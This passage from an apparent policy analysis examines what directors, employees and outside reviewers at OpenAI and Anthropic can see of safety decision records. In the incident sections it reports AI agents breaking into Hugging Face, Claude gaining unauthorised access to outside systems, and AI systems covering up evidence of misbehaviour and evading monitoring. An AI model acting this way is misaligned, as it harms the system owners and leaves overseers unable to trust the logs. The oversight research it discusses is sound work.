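The April 2025 Preparedness Framework is vaguer about what directors receive. It says the committee will have "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports and information from leadership as necessary for oversight. The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action. These powers are strong, but most of them require a director to act first.

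In the original version of its framework, a beta from December 2023, OpenAI (2023) promised that the board would receive appropriate documentation "without needing to proactively ask". The team that ran the tests would also send the board a monthly report on test results, forecasts and possible protective measures. When the chair of the Safety Advisory Group forwarded a case to the chief executive, the board would get a copy, with the proposed next steps and the reasons for them.

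| What directors could receive or do | Beta framework, December 2023 | Framework of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents on decisions | Sent to the board without a request | Committee can review decisions and require reports |
| Regular report on risks | Monthly, to the board as well as leadership | Not stated |
| Cases before the advisory group | Copy to the board when the case goes to leadership | Recommendation and rationale go to leadership; a copy for directors is not stated |
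| Documented reports and decisions | Visible to the board | OpenAI documents the advisory group's reasoning; directors' access is not stated |
| Reversal of a decision | Board | Board |

The copy of each case was probably the most valuable of these. Directors who received the advisers' reasons at the same time as the chief executive could tell whether he later rejected their advice. Under the 2025 text, directors have to suspect a disagreement, or at least take an interest in the case, before asking for the papers.

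The 2025 framework keeps the 2023 sentence on visibility and the power to require reports almost unchanged, except that the committee has replaced the board. OpenAI removed the promises around that sentence. In the 2025 framework's list of key changes, OpenAI says it clarified its governance process and describes the advisory group's role, but doesn't mention that directors no longer receive the papers automatically.

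The loss may be smaller in practice, because the reports and briefings OpenAI promised in September 2024 include some of what the old wording covered, and OpenAI may have seen no need to repeat them. But a blog post is a less secure place for these promises than the framework, because an employee who wants to know whether the company is breaking its own rules will look in the framework. OpenAI could restore the old wording in the new version it was preparing in August 2026.

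OpenAI's November 2026 wording makes the advisory group's review of safety determinations optional, and seems to make the committee's oversight of them optional too. If so, staff or executives could settle some questions about training and internal use without a director seeing them.

Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a different board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. That board and the Safety and Security Committee both see material changes to the framework. OpenAI doesn't specify which documents about individual models the Irish directors receive, even though their company is the legal provider of those models in the EU.

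### The 2025 agreements with the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a charity, and the charity still controls its business. When OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it negotiated terms with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both offices supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement that she did not object to the change, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI.

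The terms keep the Safety and Security Committee within the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The committee can oversee and review safety practices across the group. It can also require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model falls below the framework's thresholds. The power to halt a release goes beyond the 2025 framework, which lets the committee review decisions and the full board reverse them. The committee could therefore halt a release because it distrusted a score of 66 per cent, without having to prove that the true figure was 70.

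As the committee's chair, Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on the board of the company that builds the models. This gives him some independence from the business, but would ordinarily exclude him from meetings where the company's directors discuss a release. The California memorandum therefore allows him to observe all of the company's board meetings and receive the information its directors get about AI safety.

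Kolter's access depends on what the company's directors receive, so if the executives don't tell them about a failed test, he won't receive a paper on it either. He can still use the committee's separate power to demand one, but only if he knows what to ask for.

After the agreements, Kolter told the Associated Press that they largely confirmed powers the committee already had, including the ability to request a delay until the company took certain precautions. He declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee has had no reason to object or has failed to object when it had one.

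The agreements mainly add durability. OpenAI could easily rewrite its own framework, but it would find it much harder to abandon terms it had agreed to with two state attorneys general. The agreements don't restore the monthly report or the automatic copy of each case.

### A director's right to inspect the books

Section 220(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law also lets a director examine a corporation's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the position of director. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Delaware Court of Chancery, where the company has to prove that the director's purpose is improper.

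In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the court called a director's right to information "essentially unfettered" and ordered a hotel company to give a dissenting director material that his colleagues had withheld. A board generally can't use legal privilege to keep its lawyers' advice from one of its members. The court recognised exceptions, such as when the board has openly formed a special committee or when the director and the company have become clear adversaries.

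Anthropic is a Delaware corporation (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), so its directors have this right. A director could ask for the original comments on a Risk Report, the Responsible Scaling Officer's notes on what a threshold means, or the file on a rejected complaint. The policy does not guarantee directors access to any of these, except perhaps the comments. A director would easily establish the purpose, since the board has to approve changes to the policy and, in some cases, the report itself.

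A director's right to inspect company records doesn't require the company to create them, so a director who asks for the chief executive's reasons may find that nobody wrote them down. Suing to enforce the right takes time and damages relations with colleagues. Most directors would rather ask the chief executive informally, and the right helps mainly because both of them know the director has it.

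A director's right to see records applies to the corporation on whose board the director sits. Kolter is a director of the OpenAI Foundation, so his right clearly covers the Foundation's papers, but the company's test results may be in the company's own files. The observer's access in the California memorandum therefore matters, because his right as a director may not cover those files.

A trustee of Anthropic's Trust has no equivalent right, because section 220(d) covers only directors. As a shareholder, the Trust has a narrower right of inspection under Delaware law, which a later section describes. The shares Anthropic created for the Trust in 2023 also came with a right to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company.

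Trustees might see more through the directors they elect. The court in *Kalisman* said that when a director serves as a shareholder's representative, the shareholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. Anthropic could reply that the directors the Trust elects owe their duties to the company and don't represent the trustees in this sense. A judge might accept either argument, so trustees would be unwise to rely on winning.

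That leaves the promises in Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic's board can change. The board has to consult the Trust first but doesn't need its consent, so it could remove the briefings or the power to approve reviewers over the trustees' objections. Since the trustees elect most of the board, directors would hesitate to do this openly, but they might accept a gradual weakening that nobody considered worth contesting.

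### The GPT-4 test in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, with some users of its Bing search engine in India. The two companies' joint safety board was supposed to approve such uses in advance but had not approved this test.

The public learned about the test in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to the *New York Times*. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he corrected himself, saying that Bing had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

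OpenAI's directors had also learned of it by accident. According to Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), an employee stopped one of the independent directors on the way out of a six-hour board meeting and asked about the breach. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had mentioned it in the meeting.

Hagey also describes a director who did ask for papers. Altman had told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. Toner later said in a podcast interview that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that this made it almost impossible for them to know how well those processes worked.

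OpenAI rejected her wider criticism. Bret Taylor, who became chair of the board after Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, pointed to an outside law firm's review, which had concluded that the directors did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety. That finding is about why the directors acted a year later, and they could still have heard about the India test from someone in a corridor. Microsoft's account is more relevant to how serious the breach was. If the test was small and the joint board would have approved it anyway, few users can have been at risk.

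The two episodes show that a right to inspect documents helps directors only if they know what to ask for. Toner knew that there were supposed to be three approvals, so she could ask for them, and she learned from the missing papers that the board had the wrong information. Nobody could have asked for the approval of the Indian test without knowing that the test existed, so the legal right of inspection that the directors already had in 2022 was of no use to them.

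OpenAI's later arrangements might not have helped much either. Under the 2023 framework, directors would have received a copy of each case that went through the advisory group, but a test run without the review would have produced no case to copy. The test might have appeared in the monthly report if the testing team knew about it. Under the 2025 framework, the committee would have had to ask. The committee's regular contact with safety staff, a more orderly version of the conversation in the corridor, would be the most likely way for directors to find out.

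Anthropic's quarterly updates would probably work better for this kind of breach. If an employee reported that someone had released a model without the required approval, Anthropic would have to tell the board within about three months, even if the executives considered the complaint unfounded. But the employee in Hagey's account only asked a director a question, which might not count as a report.

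### Is notice after a decision enough?

Critics have a good case against notifying directors only after the fact. Once a developer has launched a model, customers depend on it and it brings in revenue, so withdrawing it costs far more than delaying the launch would have. Directors who object at that stage are asking colleagues to admit a public mistake. The papers directors receive will also tend to support the decision, because people wrote them to justify it or finished them once they knew what it would be.

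Anthropic's trustees face a longer delay. Their main remedy is to elect different directors, who would then have to persuade or replace the executives. This might change how Anthropic handles its next model, but it would be far too slow to affect the model the report covers.

The usual reply is that boards should supervise a company and leave its managers to run it. Under Delaware law, directors direct the business and may delegate the daily work. Most directors have other jobs and meet a few times a year, while a large developer may make dozens of decisions about models and safeguards a year. If the board had to vote on each one, it would delay urgent repairs or approve decisions with little review. A board that has approved a release is also poorly placed to investigate it, because it would be examining its own judgement.

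The need to act quickly also supports this reply, because a rule requiring a board meeting first might have delayed OpenAI's August 2026 warning about Astra, which the company published the day after reaching its conclusion.

Directors and trustees need information that doesn't depend on the goodwill of the people they supervise. Delaware's Supreme Court considered this in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell killed three people. Managers had received warnings about hygiene, but the board's minutes contained no sign that directors had heard about them. Blue Bell argued that it complied with food regulations and that managers told the board about operations in general. The court allowed the case against the directors to proceed because a shareholder had plausibly alleged that they had made no effort to set up a board-level system for monitoring food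 safety.

A board that receives Anthropic's Risk Reports and quarterly updates, or a committee that gets the briefings OpenAI promised in 2024, is in a much better position than Blue Bell's board was. OpenAI's 2025 framework on its own compares less favorably, because it provides a power to ask for reports but no system for receiving them.

The argument about running the company weighs against having directors and trustees vote on every release, but it has little force against showing them the papers first. Anthropic's 2025 rule gave them the decision and the evidence before the company proceeded, without requiring their consent. If one of them noticed, for example, that the advisers had wanted a new test within 90 days and the chief executive had allowed 180, they could still ask her why before the release. For urgent safety repairs, a developer could send the papers afterwards and record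 the reason for the exception.

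## What may employees see?

Anthropic gives its full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest of its regular staff. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advice that followed, but OpenAI doesn't promise them the documents themselves. Both companies have channels for reporting suspected breaches. Several laws protect people who use such channels, but none of those protections entitles an employee to read a decision record.

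Employees are useful readers because they can compare what the company publishes with its internal records. GovAI observed that Anthropic's Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting, so outsiders have little to check them against. In the imaginary release, the system card included a score of 66 per cent but left out a second score of 72 per cent. An employee who had read the evidence report would know about the second score and could ask why the company omitted it. A director could ask too, but the engineer who ran the test is more likely to notice that the omission matters.

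The people who write the public summary will probably take more care over it if several hundred colleagues can compare it with the full text.

### Anthropic's 200-employee rule

Anthropic used to promise its full Risk Reports to all "regular-clearance" staff, meaning employees with ordinary access to company information. Version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, instead requires it to share the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees. Regular-clearance staff as a whole receive a "minimally-redacted" version.

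Anthropic explained in the change log that some information may be important to the risk assessment but so sensitive that fewer people inside the company should have it, especially as the company grows. For instance, a report might describe a weakness in a filter on biology questions, and each extra reader makes a leak slightly more likely. Limiting readership could also improve the full report, because its writers may describe such a weakness more frankly to 200 colleagues than to the whole company.

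Anthropic says the passages it withholds from most staff may be material to its conclusions, so those employees can no longer check the whole argument. They also may not know what is missing. Anthropic must disclose each redaction in the public version and aims to justify it briefly, but the policy doesn't require it to disclose redactions in the staff version.

Anthropic also chooses the 200. The policy doesn't require the group to include the people who ran the tests, or anyone from outside the teams whose work the report describes. Executives would still struggle to keep a serious misstatement quiet among 200 people. But the minimum doesn't rise with the size of the company, so if Anthropic keeps hiring, the group could become a much smaller share of the staff.

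These employees can help decide whether a report needs outside review. According to Anthropic's policy, they will be able to raise concerns if they think the public version is too heavily redacted for its readers to judge the conclusions. Their concerns don't trigger a review, though. They have to persuade the executives, the board or the Trust, and the executives have already approved the report.

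Directors and trustees also receive the executives' decision and the internal feedback, which even the 200 aren't entitled to see. An engineer who criticised a draft can check whether the final report reflects the criticism, but has no right to see what the chief executive read about it. The policy sets no date for sharing the report with staff, so they may get it too late to question a decision that depends on it.

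Anthropic shares its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals, more widely. All full-time employees receive it, while the public gets a redacted version. Any of these employees can therefore check whether the public version leaves out something the company told its staff it would do.

### What OpenAI employees can request

Under section 5.1 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, employees may request and receive a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on capability levels and safeguards, subject to "certain limits for highly sensitive information". Section 5.1 covers staff access in one sentence, and Appendix B, on decision-making, doesn't mention it.

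OpenAI doesn't define those limits or name the person who applies them. It also doesn't promise to tell employees when a summary omits something. It sets no deadline for a reply, so an employee who asks before a launch could receive the summary after it.

The summary need not include the leadership's final decision or the advisory group's reasons, although OpenAI promises to document those reasons. In the imaginary release, an employee could learn that the advisers wanted a new test within 90 days. She would have to learn from another source that the chief executive had allowed 180, and the summary might not include the advisers' reasons for choosing 90.

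An employee might not see both test scores, because whoever writes the summary decides how much detail to include. A summary is therefore a weak check on a published claim. If the same team writes the summary and the system card, it could leave an awkward result out of both.

The right applies to some decisions that the public never hears about. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning only for major deployments, but its framework also covers some systems that only employees use. A researcher who works with such a system could ask what the tests found and which safeguards the advisers recommended, but she would first have to know or suspect that a review took place.

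OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains no similar right. It requires a written justification, along with the conditions under which that justification might fail. This record would be especially useful to staff who monitor a model after release. An engineer who knew that the approval depended on a particular filter would see at once why a failure of that filter was serious. OpenAI may give these staff the justification, but the framework doesn't require it to.

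### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Anthropic has a separate policy for reporting suspected breaches of its scaling policy. The version published in December 2025 covered only such breaches and left other misconduct to unpublished policies, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an analysis by a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. Staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, a reporting tool. Reports went to Jared Kaplan, who was the Responsible Scaling Officer at the time, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned Kaplan's own conduct. AIWI thought that research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models could probably use the channel too.

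Anthropic released a revised policy to its staff in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. The revision added reporting channels and the informal inquiries described earlier. An informal inquiry suits an employee who has noticed a discrepancy but doesn't know whether it is a breach. If there is an innocent explanation, such as a later test that replaced the one she remembers, she can find it out without accusing anyone.

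The July 2026 scaling policy requires that employees be able to choose who receives their concerns. The options must include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. This choice matters because the officer also approves Risk Reports and interprets the policy. Suppose an employee wants to complain that the officer has read a threshold too narrowly. The officer might consider this a disagreement about interpretation, but the employee can take it to the other executive without settling that question first.

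Anthropic must then investigate, document the report and its findings, and correct any breach it confirms. It may also notify the public of a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but it doesn't have to. The scaling policy doesn't require Anthropic to share the findings with the person who reported the problem. She could therefore never learn whether the company confirmed a breach, even if the findings would have reassured her.

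Anthropic promises people who make reports that it will protect them from retaliation. It also says it won't use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of an employer, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. That commitment doesn't release anyone from a duty of confidentiality. A former employee could say she thought a Risk Report was misleading, but she might break a confidentiality agreement if she quoted the redacted passage that convinced her.

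### Raising a concern at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) divides reports into misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns" and handles the two differently. Misconduct includes breaking the law and intentionally violating OpenAI's policies on AI safety. An AI Safety Concern is a good-faith worry that a model or product could cause harm, and OpenAI's examples include non-compliance with the Preparedness Framework.

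OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. If the allegation is credible, an investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The person who made the report should normally get an update within 30 days. If the allegation is serious enough, OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee.

When an employee raises a safety concern, OpenAI's Compliance team consults relevant experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are, or pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the employee when the review ends, but its policy doesn't require the reviewers to collect documents or make findings.

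OpenAI has a reasonable argument for the lighter process. Many safety concerns are disagreements about judgment, such as how much weight to give a test score, and colleagues might stop voicing them if each one led to interviews and a search for culprits. The argument is weaker for a breach of the framework. Whether the advisory group received a report on a model is a factual question that someone can answer by looking for the report. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to "appropriately investigate" potential non-compliance, which is hard to reconcile with a review that it declines to call an investigation.

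An employee may also be unable to tell whether she is reporting misconduct or a safety concern. In the imaginary release, the filter was off for one group of customers. That would be misconduct if somebody deliberately switched it off in violation of OpenAI's rules, but a safety concern if the cause was a technical fault. She sees only that the filter is off, and finding out why would take an investigation.

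OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was "grounded in sound reasoning, and informed by meaningful debate". An employee who sees only a summary of the recommendation would have trouble judging this. She would need to see the advisers' reasons, and the chief executive's if they were different.

Keeping evidence of a discrepancy can be risky. Under OpenAI's policy, bypassing access controls is a security violation, and taking documents outside the company's IT system is theft unless the law protects the act. These rules are ordinary for a company with valuable secrets, but they mean that an employee who leaves may have only her memory of a document that OpenAI still holds. Employees can at least report colleagues who destroy records they must preserve for legal proceedings or conduct business on unapproved messaging channels, since OpenAI lists both as misconduct.

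AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier AI company. It judged that the new version significantly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the previous one, although OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. But AIWI found no way for employees to appeal an outcome they disagree with, and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. Compliance decides whether a concern goes further, so a concern it considers settled need not reach a director. At Anthropic, by contrast, directors hear even about allegations that the company has rejected.

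### Laws that protect people who report

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for safety reports. According to AIWI, a developer must also send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, report to its officers and directors every quarter, and remind employees of their rights every year. AIWI noted that OpenAI didn't explicitly commit to these last three duties in its policy, although it might fulfil them in practice.

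Employees can also report concerns outside the company. OpenAI's policy refers them to the California attorney general's hotline, which takes reports about failures to comply with SB 53 and about potentially catastrophic safety problems, and they don't have to tell OpenAI first.

A breach of a voluntary framework may not be a breach of SB 53, however, because both companies address the law's requirements in separate documents. If Anthropic gave an unredacted Risk Report to only 50 employees, it would break its scaling policy but might not break California law. An employee who noticed could report it through Anthropic's own channel but might have no legal violation to report to the attorney general.

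SB 53 may also protect fewer people than the companies allow to read their records, because it protects only "covered employees", whose work involves addressing critical safety risks. By contrast, OpenAI has apparently opened its anonymous channel to everyone, which AIWI praised. A salesperson at Anthropic with regular clearance could read a Risk Report and spot a contradiction, yet not be a covered employee. Other whistleblower laws might still protect her, depending on what she reports and to whom. In *Digital Realty*, for example, the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act protects people against retaliation only if they report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so reporting inside their company isn't enough.

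AIWI therefore advises employees to consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern. In support, it reports that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the Commission involved people who had first reported internally. This figure alone doesn't show how much riskier internal reporting is than going straight to a regulator. AIWI also reports that 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers at the Commission had gone to their employer first, so most retaliation cases would involve such people even if the order made no difference.

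Illinois's SB 315 similarly combines an anonymous internal process with quarterly summaries for directors. In Europe, people can report suspected breaches of the AI Act through the AI Office's online tool, anonymously if they wish. EU whistleblower law also protects former employees, contractors and job applicants. According to the European appendix of OpenAI's policy, the law protects people who go to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when they reasonably believe that reporting to an authority could lead to evidence being concealed or destroyed. That may be a realistic worry where a company has set no retention period for its decision records.

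None of these provisions lets an employee demand a Risk Report, a recommendation or a chief executive's reasons, so their value depends on how much the company has already shown its staff. When Anthropic stopped promising the full report to all regular-clearance employees, it reduced the number of people who could give a regulator well-informed reports. An employee outside the 200 who suspects that a redacted passage undermines the conclusion can still report that suspicion, but someone else will have to obtain the passage.

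## What may outside reviewers and auditors see?

Outside reviewers can read parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports that most of the company's employees cannot. They have much less right to see records of who approved a decision, when, and who objected. Some reviewers now work inside Anthropic with nearly the same access as its staff, but only because the company invited them. An Illinois law is the first in America to require audits of large AI developers, but the requirement does not take effect until 2028.

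### Judging the reasoning and checking the procedure

An outsider can judge whether a company's reasoning about risk is sound or check whether the company followed its own procedure, and the two tasks require different documents. In the imaginary release, someone judging the reasoning would need both test scores, the method behind each, and evidence that the filter works. She would also want the worried biologist's objection, because it identifies the assumption most likely to fail. She would care little about who signed the approval.

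Someone could check the procedure without knowing any biology. They would start with the dated sign-off, and would also need the exact version of the model, the advisory group's recommendation and the minutes of its meeting. From these they could see that the chief executive had extended the deadline for a new test, and ask whether the framework allowed her to.

A company can pass one check and fail the other if it completes every required step in support of a bad argument, or releases a harmless model without the approval its rules require. Microsoft's account of the GPT-4 test in India describes the second kind of failure, because the joint safety board approved the test only afterwards. A scientist who reviewed the test's risks might have found nothing wrong.

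### When Anthropic must seek an outside review

Anthropic must complete a full external review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model (one past the company's threshold for automated research) and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to assess the conclusions. A heavily redacted chapter on biological weapons would therefore not trigger a review unless the report also covered such a model. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the automated research threshold, so it would also avoid a mandatory review if it interpreted the threshold narrowly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in any case, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

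Anthropic describes these rules as a minimum. It intends to work towards regular, comprehensive public reviews, and calls the practice an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. It invited METR to review a pilot report in 2025, before the current rules existed.

The reviewer receives a private version of the report. Anthropic may remove only what the law forbids it to share, or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights, such as the right to treat certain information as confidential. It expects to do this rarely, and it may not remove passages merely because they are sensitive or might leak. This rule is stricter than the one for the version that most employees read.

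Anthropic can divide a report among several reviewers as long as at least one of them sees each section. A biologist can then review the section on biological weapons without judging an argument about automated research. But if each reviewer sees only one section, none of them can notice that two sections rely on inconsistent assumptions.

The policy doesn't entitle reviewers to the other records that accompany a report inside the company, such as the internal feedback, the executives' decision or any minutes. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering reviewers' follow-up questions. A reviewer could ask for the sign-off then, but Anthropic could refuse without breaking its policy.

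Reviewers must address whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with its main claims, and what would reduce the risks further. They also assess the redactions, including whether any hidden passage is material to a disagreement. This is especially useful to the public because readers then know when the visible argument on a disputed point is incomplete.

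Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments may not disclose confidential information, which includes national security matters and details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Otherwise, reviewers can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

### What the reviewers found

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, with different access each time. For the pilot report, METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts, then obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. It found the redactions justified on balance. These exchanges led to several revisions of both the report and the review. METR described the process in an appendix, which gives later readers some idea of what changed.

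METR kept a clearer record of its next review, of a report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March 2026 versions of the report and explained the differences between them. In the later review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, although more analysis would have helped in places.

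In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's most critical finding, published in May, was that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion (METR, 2026). The risk might still have been very low, but the report gave the executives who approved it weaker grounds for believing so than they may have supposed. METR published its finding more than two months after the report, and Anthropic might already have acted on the report by then.

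METR reviewed the August report in two parts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the chapter on misaligned models. They relied solely on the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summed up METR's verdict as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

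One of Anthropic's own models had access to more material than these three people did. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code to review the company's risk assessment. A reviewer with that access could compare the assessment with what employees had told each other. However, Mythos 5 was hardly independent, since the assessment covered its own safety.

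For the chapter on automated research, METR had the private report and extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. A reviewer with only a report can check whether its argument is consistent, but the underlying data also allowed METR to question whether Anthropic had classified its models correctly.

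METR has also run a pilot assessment of risks from AI that developers use internally, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanked the companies for more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had involved.

All of this work concerns risk. Readers can learn from it whether the evidence supported a conclusion, but a reviewer can judge that without learning what day the Responsible Scaling Officer approved the report or whether the officer had read the internal criticism first.

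### Anthropic's yearly procedural review

Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check its procedural compliance. This reviewer does not assess whether the resulting decisions were good.

The reviewer would need the executives' sign-offs, and minutes or a resolution if the board and the Trust also had to approve a report. But the policy doesn't expressly grant access to any of these, so Anthropic could offer an interview or a written assurance instead. The policy also doesn't require anyone to publish the findings. Its conflict-of-interest rules appear in the part on Risk Report reviews, and Anthropic doesn't extend them to the procedural reviewer.

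Anthropic's 2024 list of its own lapses gives an idea of which papers a procedural check takes:

- Anyone with the dates of two rounds of tests and a copy of the policy could discover that one round was three days late.
- Noticing the replaced tasks in the autonomy test requires a description of the test as staff actually ran it.
- To spot the missing techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, a reviewer would need notes on the method and enough expertise to interpret them.
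- In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy. The plans for the tests would show this, because the results alone don't reveal what the testers intended to measure.

In most cases, Anthropic's remedy included changing the rule. The company extended the interval between tests from three months to six, clarified the wording about the tasks, and noted in the new policy that it couldn't yet predict the safety margin with confidence. It had a reasonable case for the longer interval, since the short one had led to rushed testing. But when a company finds its own breach and amends the rule, a later reader may see only the amended version, so an outside reviewer needs the wording that applied at the time.

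A reviewer who checked the paperwork only for missing signatures would not find a safeguard failure like the one in The Next Web's headline about 133 million contractor chats. To find one, she would have to compare the protections that Anthropic described in its Risk Report with logs of what its systems did.

### Investigations after an incident

Reviewers may also investigate after something has gone wrong. On 26 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published reports on the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Featured Research* lists its report as an investigation of the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration". METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

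Investigators can establish what the agents did from the records they leave, including their messages and action logs. Those records don't show who at OpenAI approved the test, why that person believed the agents were safely isolated, or whether a colleague disagreed. To learn this, METR and Redwood would have needed sign-offs, internal correspondence and interviews.

Investigators also rely on the company to find the right records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts of its models' work, which found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff discovered a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

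Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and Anthropic found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. METR could not have asked for the missing set in particular, because nobody had realised it was relevant. Preparing records for an outsider alone exposed the gap. Directors might sometimes get the same benefit by asking for a complete file instead of a particular document.

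Even a complete set of logs may be unreliable. According to its *Updates*, METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. That month it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had found vulnerabilities at Anthropic in March. Anyone who checks an official account against the logs therefore needs to know whether a model could have altered or avoided them.

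### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Their access was roughly the same as that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

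Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

This access probably includes the approval of a Risk Report, if Anthropic's own risk assessors can see it. It is less likely to include board minutes, which those assessors don't ordinarily read. The exception for legally privileged information could also leave gaps in the decision record METR sees. Lawyers often advise on difficult releases, and if their advice led an executive to impose a condition or choose a particular wording, METR might see the condition or wording but not the reason for it.

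METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material. For the November review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. These terms seem broader than the ones Anthropic announced in October, so the terms of each review are worth checking.

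Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is working under these terms to review the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, after a pilot review of the previous report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

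The tiers suit people who study models. An auditor of decisions might not need access to a model, but would need every relevant sign-off and set of minutes. A company could offer such an auditor a separate kind of access, limited to records of approvals, advice and dissents, instead of a tier on a scale that rises towards employee status.

METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access and redactions. Private interviews would be particularly useful for reconstructing decisions, because an engineer could describe an unrecorded objection without a manager listening.

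UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that OpenAI has promised an arrangement similar to Anthropic's. In September 2026 both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An auditor checking these controls would naturally ask for sign-offs and the committee's minutes. If a company refused, the auditor could object or resign, but could not use the accord to legally compel the company to hand them over.

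Amodei has since argued for a law on frontier AI based on five principles, including auditing and embedded evaluators (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

### The Illinois audit

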